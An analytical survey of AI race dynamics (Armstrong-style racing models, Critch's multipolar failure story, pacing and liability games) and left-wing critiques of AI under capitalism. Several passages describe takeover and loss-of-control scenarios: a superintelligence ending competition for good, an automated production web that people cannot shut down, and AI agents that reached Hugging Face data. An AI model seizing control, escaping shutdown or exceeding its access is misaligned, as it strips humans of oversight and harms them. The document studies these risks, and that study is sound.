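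The rat example makes this look more certain than it is. The rats lose their art because the island has no food to spare, whereas a company with large profits can pay for some things that don't help it compete. Alexander allows for this, saying that weaker competition produces waste and bad institutions without stripping everything away. How much a company must sacrifice depends on how close its rivals are, which a model can represent.

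### Alexander's answer to Land

Land uses the word "Gnon", a scrambled abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God", for the harsh laws that he thinks societies break at their peril, and he wants people to conform to them. Alexander replies that conforming gains a society very little. A society that gives up its compassion to become more competitive may last slightly longer than its neighbours, but the same process may destroy it in the next round. He also thinks Land is wrong to reject the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, there is no reason to expect the winner of the competition to value anything worth the sacrifice.

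Some of Land's fellow neoreactionaries hoped to escape competition inside a well-ordered authoritarian state. Alexander points out that outsiders would keep competing with it, so the state would have to join in, fall behind or spend more and more on its defences. He writes that "The opposite of a trap is a garden", and concludes that the gardener would have to rule everywhere. His candidate is a superintelligent AI that shares human values. Machines that design better machines might improve so quickly that one would get far ahead of everyone else and could then end the competition permanently.

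Alexander compares this gardener to a monarch, who in his view has already won and has nothing left to compete for. Real monarchs depend on generals and officials who may replace them. A superintelligence might need no supporters, but then nobody could correct it if its builders had got its values wrong. The plan also encourages the competition it is meant to end. If the first superintelligence settles the future for good, every laboratory that trusts its own values more than its rivals' has a reason to hurry.

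### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled a race for such a prize mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

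Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest leads the second by 0.2. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety more than 0.2 below the leader's, which leaves it with a chance of success just under s − 0.2. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that prospect at s(1 − e). So the second team does better by overtaking if s − 0.2 is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > 0.2/e.

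| Leader's safety | Value of overtaking to the second team | Value of staying behind, e = 0.5 | Value of staying behind, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity e = 0.5, the leader cuts its safety to 0.4, the level at which the second team no longer wants to overtake, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With e = 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. In general, the leader's safety is s = min(1, lead/e), so a lead at least as large as the enmity allows complete safety. The leader wins in every case, so the only effect the rival can have is to lower the winner's safety.

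These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With e = 0.5, the leader's expected value is 0.4 and the second team's is 0.2. If both took complete precautions, the leader would still win and the values would rise to 1 and 0.5, but the second team would then be tempted to overtake for a value of nearly 0.8. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because each team gives up something they both value to avoid losing, and both end up worse off.

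When e = 1, however, the second team's expected value is 0 whether the leader is careful or reckless, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement on safety. Alexander's trap, which everyone inside would like to leave, therefore describes rivals who could live with each other's success better than it describes bitter enemies.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, objects that his pessimism seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and suggests that 95 per cent would be enough to change the outcome. In this model, a little goodwill has only a small effect. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.95 lowers the chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 from 80 to 79 per cent. Goodwill may have a larger effect elsewhere, for example if customers will pay extra for a safer product, because it then changes which companies survive.

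### More teams and more information

A lead of 0.2 is only one possibility, so Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ, and calculate the overall risk. They compare races in which the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

The calculation is easiest when the teams know nothing, not even their own strength. If there are n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1, the formulas for the three kinds of race give these chances of disaster:

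| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know no one's strength, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind, but without that information it chooses a middling level of safety. Enmity and μ determine whether it is worse for teams to know only their own strength or everyone's.

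Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. The weak teams then take most of the risks, and in a large field the winner is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, so that differences in capability matter much more than precautions, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Both figures are much lower than those in the table because teams gain little by being careless when capability decides the race.

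### Harm without a culprit

The teams in that model know that they are gambling. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition could lead to a catastrophe even if no company and no AI system meant any harm.

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that companies let it make more of their decisions, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction, property and manufacturing, start to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web that can run without outside input. People receive cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and nobody can easily sue them while consumers appear to benefit. By the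 time people realise that the web isn't serving their long-term interests, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. The web gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries boom, and the strict ones give way. The ending is always the same because every version includes competitive pressure to produce. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the rest keep going and the straggler catches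 up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

Unlike Land, who sees a mind in the market, Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent. Critch argues that making each AI system obey its owner may not be enough, and that people may also need to reduce the competitive pressure or find ways for companies to cooperate more. Critch also considers some of these processes good, and would like to see competition among providers of regulation.

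The story gives less support to this conclusion than it seems to. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, shaped by training to produce efficiently. The AI systems' goals therefore seem to differ from their owners' goals. A manager that served its shareholders would presumably notice that they were running out of oxygen. Competition alone would force it to let them suffocate only if keeping them alive cost enough to sink the company, and in a very rich economy that cost might be tiny.

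A better version of the story starts with small concessions. A board meets its automated chief executive every week to check that it is doing what the board wants. A rival that meets once a month makes decisions faster, so the board switches to monthly meetings, then yearly ones. Every board would prefer that they all kept meeting weekly. The AI follows its instructions throughout, but the instructions cover less and less of what the owners care about. This makes Critch's mechanism plausible, although it doesn't show that the process would end in extinction. Later writers on gradual disempowerment take up that question.

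### Races without a single winner

Alexander's gardener and the Armstrong model both depend on the assumption that the first AI decides everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same assumption to conclude that even the prospect of a huge catastrophe gives nobody a reason to wait. A company that expects its rivals to build an equally dangerous AI faces the same loss whether it races or holds back, so only the advantage of being first affects its decision. This reasoning holds only if the company's own choice doesn't affect the danger. In the Armstrong model it does, because a team overtakes its rivals by being less careful.

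The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, softens the assumption. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize but does not guarantee it, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. In the main example, three labs race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule required every lab to devote the same share of its computing power to research, and that share was set to serve the labs' joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent.

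The difference arises because the labs are competing for a prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the prize contest first eliminates over 90 per cent of the extra risk. That figure depends on the order of removal, because each cause makes the other worse, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent. So a race to the bottom can happen without a prize, but in a milder form. These numbers don't measure how strong the contest between real labs is, because Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and sets the contest's strength to produce that result.

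The race may stop being a trap if first place is worth less. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) express the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. The two philosophers reply that racing increases several catastrophic risks for the winner too, and that being first may not bring lasting domination. If these points reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below 3, a state does best to hold back as long as the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar view with a two-state model. In it, self-interest can favour a moratorium, depending on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI and how uncertain the technology is.

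The finding that more teams mean more danger holds up fairly well. In Gan's model, each lab races harder as others join if the total danger at a given research share stays the same. If every new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down, but the combined risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, whereas real companies can watch one another for years and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that earn profits continuously and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, the firms risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

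If the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing, because each would earn more by racing. If the risk is high enough, permanent racing is unstable, because even a firm whose rival never slows gains by holding back for a while. If the risk is in between, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is in this middle range. Two equal firms that slow down to keep pace with safety research each have a present value of 0.40 per unit of current profit, compared with about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down when its rival never will gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced. Slowing down therefore benefits a firm only if its rival does the same. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can sustain an agreement to slow down if each threatens to race forever once the other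 breaks it.

Repeated dealings can turn a trap into a problem of trust, provided the firms think the danger is serious enough. If they think it is slight, they aren't trapped, because both prefer the race. The rest of society may not prefer it, but the model includes only the firms' profits.

With this change, ignorance no longer helps. A firm can respond only to a breach it can see, so pacing is harder to sustain when companies keep new models secret for a long time before releasing them. In Armstrong's one-off race, by contrast, a team that learns a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions and no chance to reach an agreement.

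More openness doesn't always help, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, and each knows that the other is rational, development ends at or before a definite point. If each learns slowly that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes. If each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, and not the kind that never stops, somewhat faster news can make an early stop less likely, because each prefers to wait and see whether the other stops first. Much faster news makes early stopping stable again.

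Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real open-source releases come late and leave things out, so they would have less effect.

### Liability and regulation

Armstrong and colleagues leave out liability, but it is easy to add. Suppose a team that causes a disaster suffers an extra loss of 1, so its payoff is −1 while the other teams' payoffs stay at 0. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader now has to cut its safety only to 0.7, because trying to overtake is a worse gamble for its rivals. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to 30 per cent. If every team suffers the extra loss, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Penalising only the team responsible therefore reduces the risk much more than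 making a disaster worse for every team.

An experimental race game shows how large such a penalty may need to be. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe development always pays more in that round. The company that makes more progress wins a prize of 100, but it alone risks a setback, which becomes more likely with each unsafe choice it has made. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares a company that is always safe with one that is always unsafe.

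If both companies are safe, each expects 59. An unsafe company facing a safe rival expects 121.6 if it avoids the setback, so it is stable for both to be safe only if the chance of a setback is at least about 52 per cent. Up to about 92 per cent, it is also stable for both to be unsafe. Above that, it is stable only for both to be safe. This pattern is much like Fudenberg and Koh's, although here the danger falls on the winner alone. In the experiment, falling behind also made players more likely to choose the unsafe option, which fits the Armstrong model, in which the pressure comes from the second team.

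A company held liable for harm can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone. For the largest risks, a company would have to pay before any harm occurs, for instance through fines for dangerous tests or insurance it must buy before training a model.

Regulation can directly limit how much safety teams give up. Suppose the law in the Armstrong model requires every team to have a safety level of at least 0.85. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 can then take complete precautions and still win, because its rival isn't allowed to cut safety enough to catch up. The chance of disaster falls to zero, even though the law allows a 15 per cent risk. This best case assumes that an inspector can measure a team's safety level. Real inspectors can count staff, tests and computing power, but they can't measure the probability that a new kind of AI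 will cause a disaster.

Rules about safety work may also fail to reduce the danger that comes from speed. If every lab in Gan's main example had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule on research. Audits that leave each lab free to choose its pace don't slow the race, because a lab still gains as much from being faster.

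A rule must also bind all the competitors. If only one lab in Gan's model adopts the cautious pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than if all the labs did. A single government could bind three labs in its own country, but if a fourth lab is abroad, the two governments face the same choice the labs did, and each has to judge whether the other would keep to an agreement.

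## Critics who see AI development as an extension of capitalism, 2017–2026

The race models assume that every competitor wants to win. Since 2017, critics mostly on the left have asked why they want to win and what companies will do with AI if they succeed. These critics answer both questions by pointing to capitalism, but they disagree about which part of it causes the harm and whether AI can do what its makers claim.

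### The company as a runaway machine

In 2017 Elon Musk told an interviewer that an AI built only to pick strawberries might keep improving itself until it destroyed civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. That December the science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technology companies already behave like this. He argued that start-ups try to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors while ignoring the side effects, so the people who run them find the strawberry story easy to believe.

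Chiang thinks the strawberry-picking AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thinks corporations lack it too. Their managers can presumably see when a product does harm, but he argues that under capitalism they aren't rewarded for acting on it, and they learn to accept "whatever the market decides" as the meaning of good. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

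In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, which idiolect excerpts in *Capitalism is the machine* (2024), Chiang says that AI is dangerous to the extent that it makes capitalism more powerful. He expects corporations to use it to destroy the environment and the working class for the sake of shareholder value.

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, extended the comparison to the history of corporations in a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017. He calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs, invented between 1553 and 1844. In 1844 a British law let anyone register a company, for a fee, as a legal person separate from its owners. Stross compares employees to the replaceable cells of a body, and says even a chief executive must go if he damages the company. He argues that whether a company makes cars or beer, it must bring in revenue, or it will go bust or be taken over by a bigger one.

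Stross's main example is the car industry. Together with oil companies, road builders and insurers, it lobbies for laws and roads that suit cars. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, an unintended side effect of selling cars.

One reply is that firms consist of people and have to obey the law. Employees can refuse an order, leak it or resign, and a court can fine a company or break it up. Chiang concedes that corporations don't run themselves. Stross's example of cars also supports the reply, because regulation gave them seat belts and crumple zones. He answers that regulators often come from the industry they oversee and often act too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it came in 2011, when websites already had other ways of tracking people.

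Stross also reports that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017. He blames predation by other companies. But a machine that would do anything to survive should last longer than that. The system of companies is harder to switch off than any single firm, because another firm soon replaces one that fails. Employees can restrain a firm only while it needs them, so this part of the reply weakens as companies automate.

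Chiang also says the fear of superintelligent AI reflects technologists' inability to imagine moderation, rather than a real threat. Alexander objected to this on Slate Star Codex in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts that companies resemble such an AI. Facebook's employees know that users value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He argues that this resemblance doesn't rule out a real superintelligent AI, just as a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star doesn't make fusion power impossible. Alexander adds that the worry began with Bostrom, at Oxford, and Yudkowsky, rather than in Silicon Valley, and that technology billionaires took it up later.

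Alexander is right about this, and the comparison may even count against Chiang. If corporations can understand what people value and still ignore it, a machine might do the same.

Chiang proposes a mild remedy, in which companies rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it. This works only if a considerate company can survive, and in Alexander's coffee plantation example it can't.

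### If machines do all the work

In *Marksistička ekonomija u doba veštačke inteligencije*, Varoufakis (2026) says that the AI revolution is bringing Marxists back into discussions of economics. Their theory begins with the worker, but it also makes the surprising prediction that automation will eventually hurt capitalists.

Marx measured the rate of profit as s/(c + v), where s is the surplus value that workers produce beyond their wages, c is the cost of machinery and materials, and v is wages. Suppose a firm spends 60 on machinery and 40 on wages, and its workers produce twice what it pays them. The surplus is 40 and the profit rate is 40/(60 + 40), or 40 per cent. If machines replace most of the workers, the firm might spend 90 on machinery and 10 on wages. The surplus then falls to 10 and the profit rate to 10/(90 + 10), or 10 per cent.

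| Case | Machinery (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| After automation | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| After automation, workers unpaid | 90 | 0 | 20 | 22% |
| After automation, cheaper machinery | 15 | 10 | 10 | 40% |

After automation, the remaining workers add a total value of 20. Even if they worked for nothing, the rate of profit would rise only to 20/90, or 22 per cent, so cutting wages can't restore the old rate. But if the same machines cost 15 instead of 90, the rate would return to 40 per cent.

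Competition makes firms automate even though, on Marx's account, doing so lowers the average rate of profit for all of them. This would be a trap like those in the race models.

The prediction that AI will destroy profits may be wrong. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay the same and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, the general rate of profit can't fall. Some Marxists dispute his assumptions, but anyone who predicts that AI will destroy profits still needs a further reason, such as rising wages.

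The theory is harder to apply if machines do all the work. Wages and surplus value are then both zero, so the profit rate is zero too. If machines also build the machines, c contains no labour either, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Yet a robot farm that uses up 100 tonnes of grain a year as seed and fuel, and harvests 110, has 10 tonnes left over for its owner to keep. Marx's formula can't be used to calculate the owner's return.

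Some Marxists have considered what would happen if machines became workers. Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue in *Inhuman Power* (2019) that an AI with fully general abilities could in principle take the worker's place in Marx's theory, so capitalism might continue without people. In *Free Robot Labour!*, Hughes (2026) introduces a book in which the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly is more hopeful. Kelly expects capitalists to give artificial workers the right to sell their own labour, as human workers do, and thinks these workers will then become comrades in the struggle against capitalism. It isn't clear why a company would pay wages to a machine it could own.

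In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) expects "artificial universal machines" by 2040. The term draws on a version of the labour theory of value that treats human workers as universal machines, able to take on any task. If this flexibility is what distinguishes human labour from machines, a machine that had it too would remove the distinction. Villarreal thinks such machines would bring a new phase of class struggle and a new economic logic. This seems more promising than extending the older theory to cover robots, though it means Marx's theory of profit would no longer describe the economy.

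Giving labour a special role is also a problem. The economist John Roemer showed in 1982 that when an economy makes profits, steel or energy is "exploited" in the same technical sense as labour. The reason to care about workers in particular is that they are people and need their wages to live.

Mainstream economics explains profit without the concept of surplus value. Owners earn an ordinary return because machines are scarce and because owners have to wait for their money and risk losing it. They earn more if they have something rivals can't copy, such as a patent or a much better model. On this view, a company with no workers can be very profitable, as long as someone can afford its products.

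Much of the labour critique holds without Marx's formula. In *Marx on AI*, Dillow (2026) objects to writers who ask how "we" should use technology, because capitalists mostly make that decision, and they make it in their own interests. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner, that employers sometimes installed expensive machinery to break trade unions. This argument is about power, so it does not depend on a particular theory of profit.

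The writer Cory Doctorow similarly says, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), that AI companies attract investors by promising that an employer will replace a worker with AI, keep half of the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. The AI company can charge this much only while its rivals have nothing as good. If several companies sell equally capable models, the price falls towards the cost of running them, and most of the salary goes to the employer or its customers, though the worker still loses all of it.

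### Whose skill is in the machine

In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), Matteo Pasquinelli argues that AI has developed more by copying the way people organise work than by copying the brain. The nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage designed his calculating engines after seeing how a large calculation could be divided into steps so simple that people with little training could do them. Once managers had divided the work this way, a machine could take over the steps. On this view, a language model does the same with the written record of more skilled work.

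In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) extracted the way two cultural heritage scholars reason, using only their published work (about 1,742 pages in one case), and used the results to instruct a language model. Three senior academics who assessed the resulting bots judged that their peer reviews and student supervision met the standard, and placed both bots at or above the level of an Australian senior lecturer. They had more reservations about the lectures, partly because the scripts left no room for questions.

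An experiment with two scholars from one field shows that this can be done, but it provides little evidence about how many other scholars it would work for. The model had also learned from an enormous amount of other text, so not all of its skill came from the two scholars. Still, nobody had to watch them at work, because the publishing they needed to do for their careers had already produced the raw material.

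Pasquinelli's account fits language models well, but it doesn't fit all AI. Chiang mentions AlphaGo Zero, which became the world's best player of the board game Go within days by playing only against itself, without using any record of human games. If more AI learns this way, workers will have a weaker claim that the machine contains their knowledge, though they could still claim a share of what it produces on other grounds.

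### Data, minerals and cheap labour

Other critics look at what the industry takes from people who don't work for it. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff describes how companies turn people's behaviour into a product. A search engine needs a user's query to answer it, but it also records what the user clicks on, when and where. Zuboff calls this extra data "behavioural surplus". Companies use it to predict what people will do, then sell advertisers the chance to act on the predictions.

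Stross thinks this could have gone differently. He says the mistake was the 1995 decision to pay for the public web with advertising. Advertisers compete for attention, and each person has at most 168 hours of it a week, so companies had to learn more and more about them to get a larger share.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, extends Zuboff's argument to the frontier labs. He says investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, despite annual losses of $13.5 billion, because it would have exclusive access to the behavioural data of billions of people. This inference is weak because a lab can earn money by charging programmers for code, without selling predictions about them, and investors may be betting on that. Zuboff's mechanism describes Google's and Facebook's advertising much better than it describes selling access to a model.

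In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford traces AI to the lithium mines, power stations and low-paid workers it depends on. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial powers. She argues that the companies take other people's writing and art as training material, pay workers in countries such as Kenya very little to label data and filter out disturbing text, and justify all this with a mission to benefit humanity. In her account, they also warn that a worse empire will win if they don't, which is how people in the labs often talk about China.

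International Viewpoint's *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work* puts the number of exploited "data workers" in the millions. It describes AI as an extreme form of Taylorism, the practice of dividing work into small tasks that managers can measure and control.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes how companies build data centres faster than anyone can build renewable power or extend the grid, so some operators install gas generators on site. Musk's company xAI did this at its Colossus 1 data centre, and the pollution led to protests and legal action.

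Luccioni and LaCroix also cite an estimate that AI agents would need 200 gigawatts to take over Google's 13.7 billion daily searches, almost half of the average load on the US grid. That comes to about 350 watt-hours per search, roughly what a fridge uses in eight hours. An agent might need a lot of energy for a long comparison of flights and hotels, but checking when the post office closes doesn't require such an agent. The figure is best read as a warning about what would happen if companies used agents for everything.

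Capitalism isn't the only system that produces these harms. Soviet industry was also very polluting, and a state-owned data centre would need the same electricity and much the same minerals. Governments can also limit the damage without changing who owns the industry. Luccioni and LaCroix report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction. The critics' best point is that a company that pays for its electricity but not for its pollution will build more than it would if it paid for both, while the people who live next to the generators bear the harm without sharing in the profit.

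### What the builders believe

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that profit can't fully explain why anyone set out to build a machine with general intelligence. They blame a bundle of beliefs that they call TESCREAL. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, believers in the first four look forward, respectively, to people improving themselves with technology, unlimited progress, runaway machine intelligence and life spreading through the universe. Rationalism here means an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing. Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

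Gebru and Torres trace these beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the beliefs make a dangerous and poorly defined project look like a moral duty. If a superintelligent machine could create a paradise for trillions of future people, almost any sacrifice today seems small. Maréchal says the idea has reached the stock market, because SpaceX's pitch to investors in June 2026 relied heavily on the claim that superintelligence is near. She pairs this "AI cult" with the Dark Enlightenment, the movement Land joined, and calls the combination technofascism.

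Some critics of the acronym are also on the left. In 2023 Hughes and Eli Sennesh argued that it works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out a long tradition of left-wing futurism. The label covers people who want opposite things. An effective altruist who campaigns to pause AI and an investor who wants to speed it up may both think superintelligence is possible, so this shared belief doesn't explain what either of them does. Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true, as Alexander said in reply to Chiang. But the history of these ideas may help explain why people in the labs took superintelligence seriously when most other companies didn't.

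Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, also uses the word technofascism, but he warns against paying too much attention to what billionaires say. He is more interested in infrastructure, such as the software Palantir sells to armies and immigration authorities. His explanation starts with money. In a talk that Communis published as *The Dead Labour of Thought* (2026), he asks how an industry that needs so much capital and energy, and promises to put so many people out of work, could avoid turning to the state for protection.

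This is a plausible reason for AI companies to seek government support, but it isn't yet a reason to expect fascism. Railways and nuclear power also needed large investments and state help, which many democracies provided. Fuchs, in *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, associates fascism with terror, a cult of leadership, nationalism, the division of people into friends and enemies, and militant patriarchy. A company can ask for cheap electricity without any of these. *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme / From Technofascism to Vectofascism* complains that the word has spread so widely because it does little more than describe the news. Toscano himself reports that Palantir's chief executive presented himself as a progressive after the Democrats won the 2026 midterm elections, which looks more like opportunism than conviction.

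Toscano also thinks the industry profits from fear. He points to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, which says AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Luccioni and LaCroix similarly argue that a warning about a product's terrible power also advertises it. A prospectus is poor evidence for this, because a company that hides a serious risk from investors can expect them to sue. Chiang considered the theory in 2017 and rejected it. If the warnings were a trick to distract the public from Facebook, he wrote, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest ones, but he was "pretty complacent about AI".

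### An economy with the wrong goal

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most constructive of these arguments. In AI research, the alignment problem is how to make AI systems act in line with human values. O'Neill and colleagues say that we can hardly expect this of systems produced by an economy with other priorities. An economy that aims at endless growth would in effect train its AI to pursue endless growth, and a superintelligent AI with that goal might treat people as just another resource.

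O'Neill and colleagues draw their remedies from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. The main one is satisficing, which means getting enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one. A town might want every home to be warm and its river clean enough to swim in, and be content when it has both. They would also limit the energy that data centres use, turn the leading labs into collectively owned non-profits, and govern AI as a global commons. They prefer AI tools that help a person with a specific problem over agents that act on their own.

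The step from the economy's goal to the machine's goal is the weakest part of the argument. Labs train models to predict text and complete tasks, not to raise GDP. A cooperative using the same methods could produce a model that deceives people in the same way. Asking for "enough" doesn't remove the danger either. A machine told to make only a hundred paperclips might still seize more resources to be completely certain it had made them.

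O'Neill and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that competition and profit reward speed over safety, but the proposed change of ownership may not help much. OpenAI began as a non-profit. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, no team is trying to make money, yet rivals who dislike each other enough still cut their precautions, and two cooperatives could do the same. A single international laboratory, which O'Neill and colleagues also discuss, deals with the race more directly, because it would leave nobody to race against if every country joined.

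O'Neill and colleagues' evidence on work shows more clearly how profit can lead AI in a bad direction. They compared 417 occupations using estimates of automation from 2013 and 2023. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be the ones people liked least. In the 2023 estimates, this relationship weakens or reverses, and AI threatens satisfying jobs such as teaching and therapy. O'Neill and colleagues want AI to do the work that people dislike. Companies, however, automate jobs to save money, and they may save more by replacing a well-paid person who loves the work than a badly paid one who hates it. A tax or a subsidy could change that calculation without ending economic growth.

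Some of these critics also suggest that advanced AI could overcome the old objection that economic planning requires calculations that are too difficult. That would answer only part of Hayek's case, because faster computation wouldn't give planners local knowledge, such as the fact that a machine is standing idle in someone's workshop. An AI that talked to millions of people every day might gather such knowledge, although Zuboff would presumably be concerned about who else had access to the conversations.

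Luccioni and LaCroix share many of these concerns, but they think that treating "AI" as one thing makes them harder to address. A small program that finds tumours in medical images and a large language model are both AI, but they need vastly different amounts of resources. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small, while large language models cause most of the new demand for data centres, so calling both "AI" lets people use the benefits of the small programs to justify the large ones.

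Blaming AI can also protect the people responsible. Luccioni and LaCroix say that when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in July 2026 to look at data held by the AI platform Hugging Face, people discussed the agents' strange behaviour instead of the company's security failures. They want governments to apply existing negligence and consumer protection laws, and to write new ones for particular uses of AI.

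This is good advice for many harms, but Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they say that policies for "AI" in general must fail. They themselves report that the EU's AI Act now requires companies to mark AI-generated content, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do so. "Medicine" is also a loose category that includes aspirin and chemotherapy, and countries regulate it with different rules for different drugs. Specific rules may also miss a danger that comes from the race as a whole. For example, a law on hiring software won't slow a lab that has skipped safety tests to stay ahead of a rival.

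### Whether the abilities are real

These critics disagree most sharply about what AI can do. O'Neill and colleagues think that machines with general intelligence are coming and could threaten humanity. Many others on the left have called such talk marketing. Villarreal quotes an autumn 2025 editorial in the magazine *n+1* that called AI a "weak, narrow, crude machine" and predicted that its progress would stall. The editorial relied on the linguist Emily Bender, who describes language models as "stochastic parrots" that recombine the text they were trained on. *Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism*, published on the Blog of the APA in March 2025, called the usefulness of generative AI "somewhat unclear".

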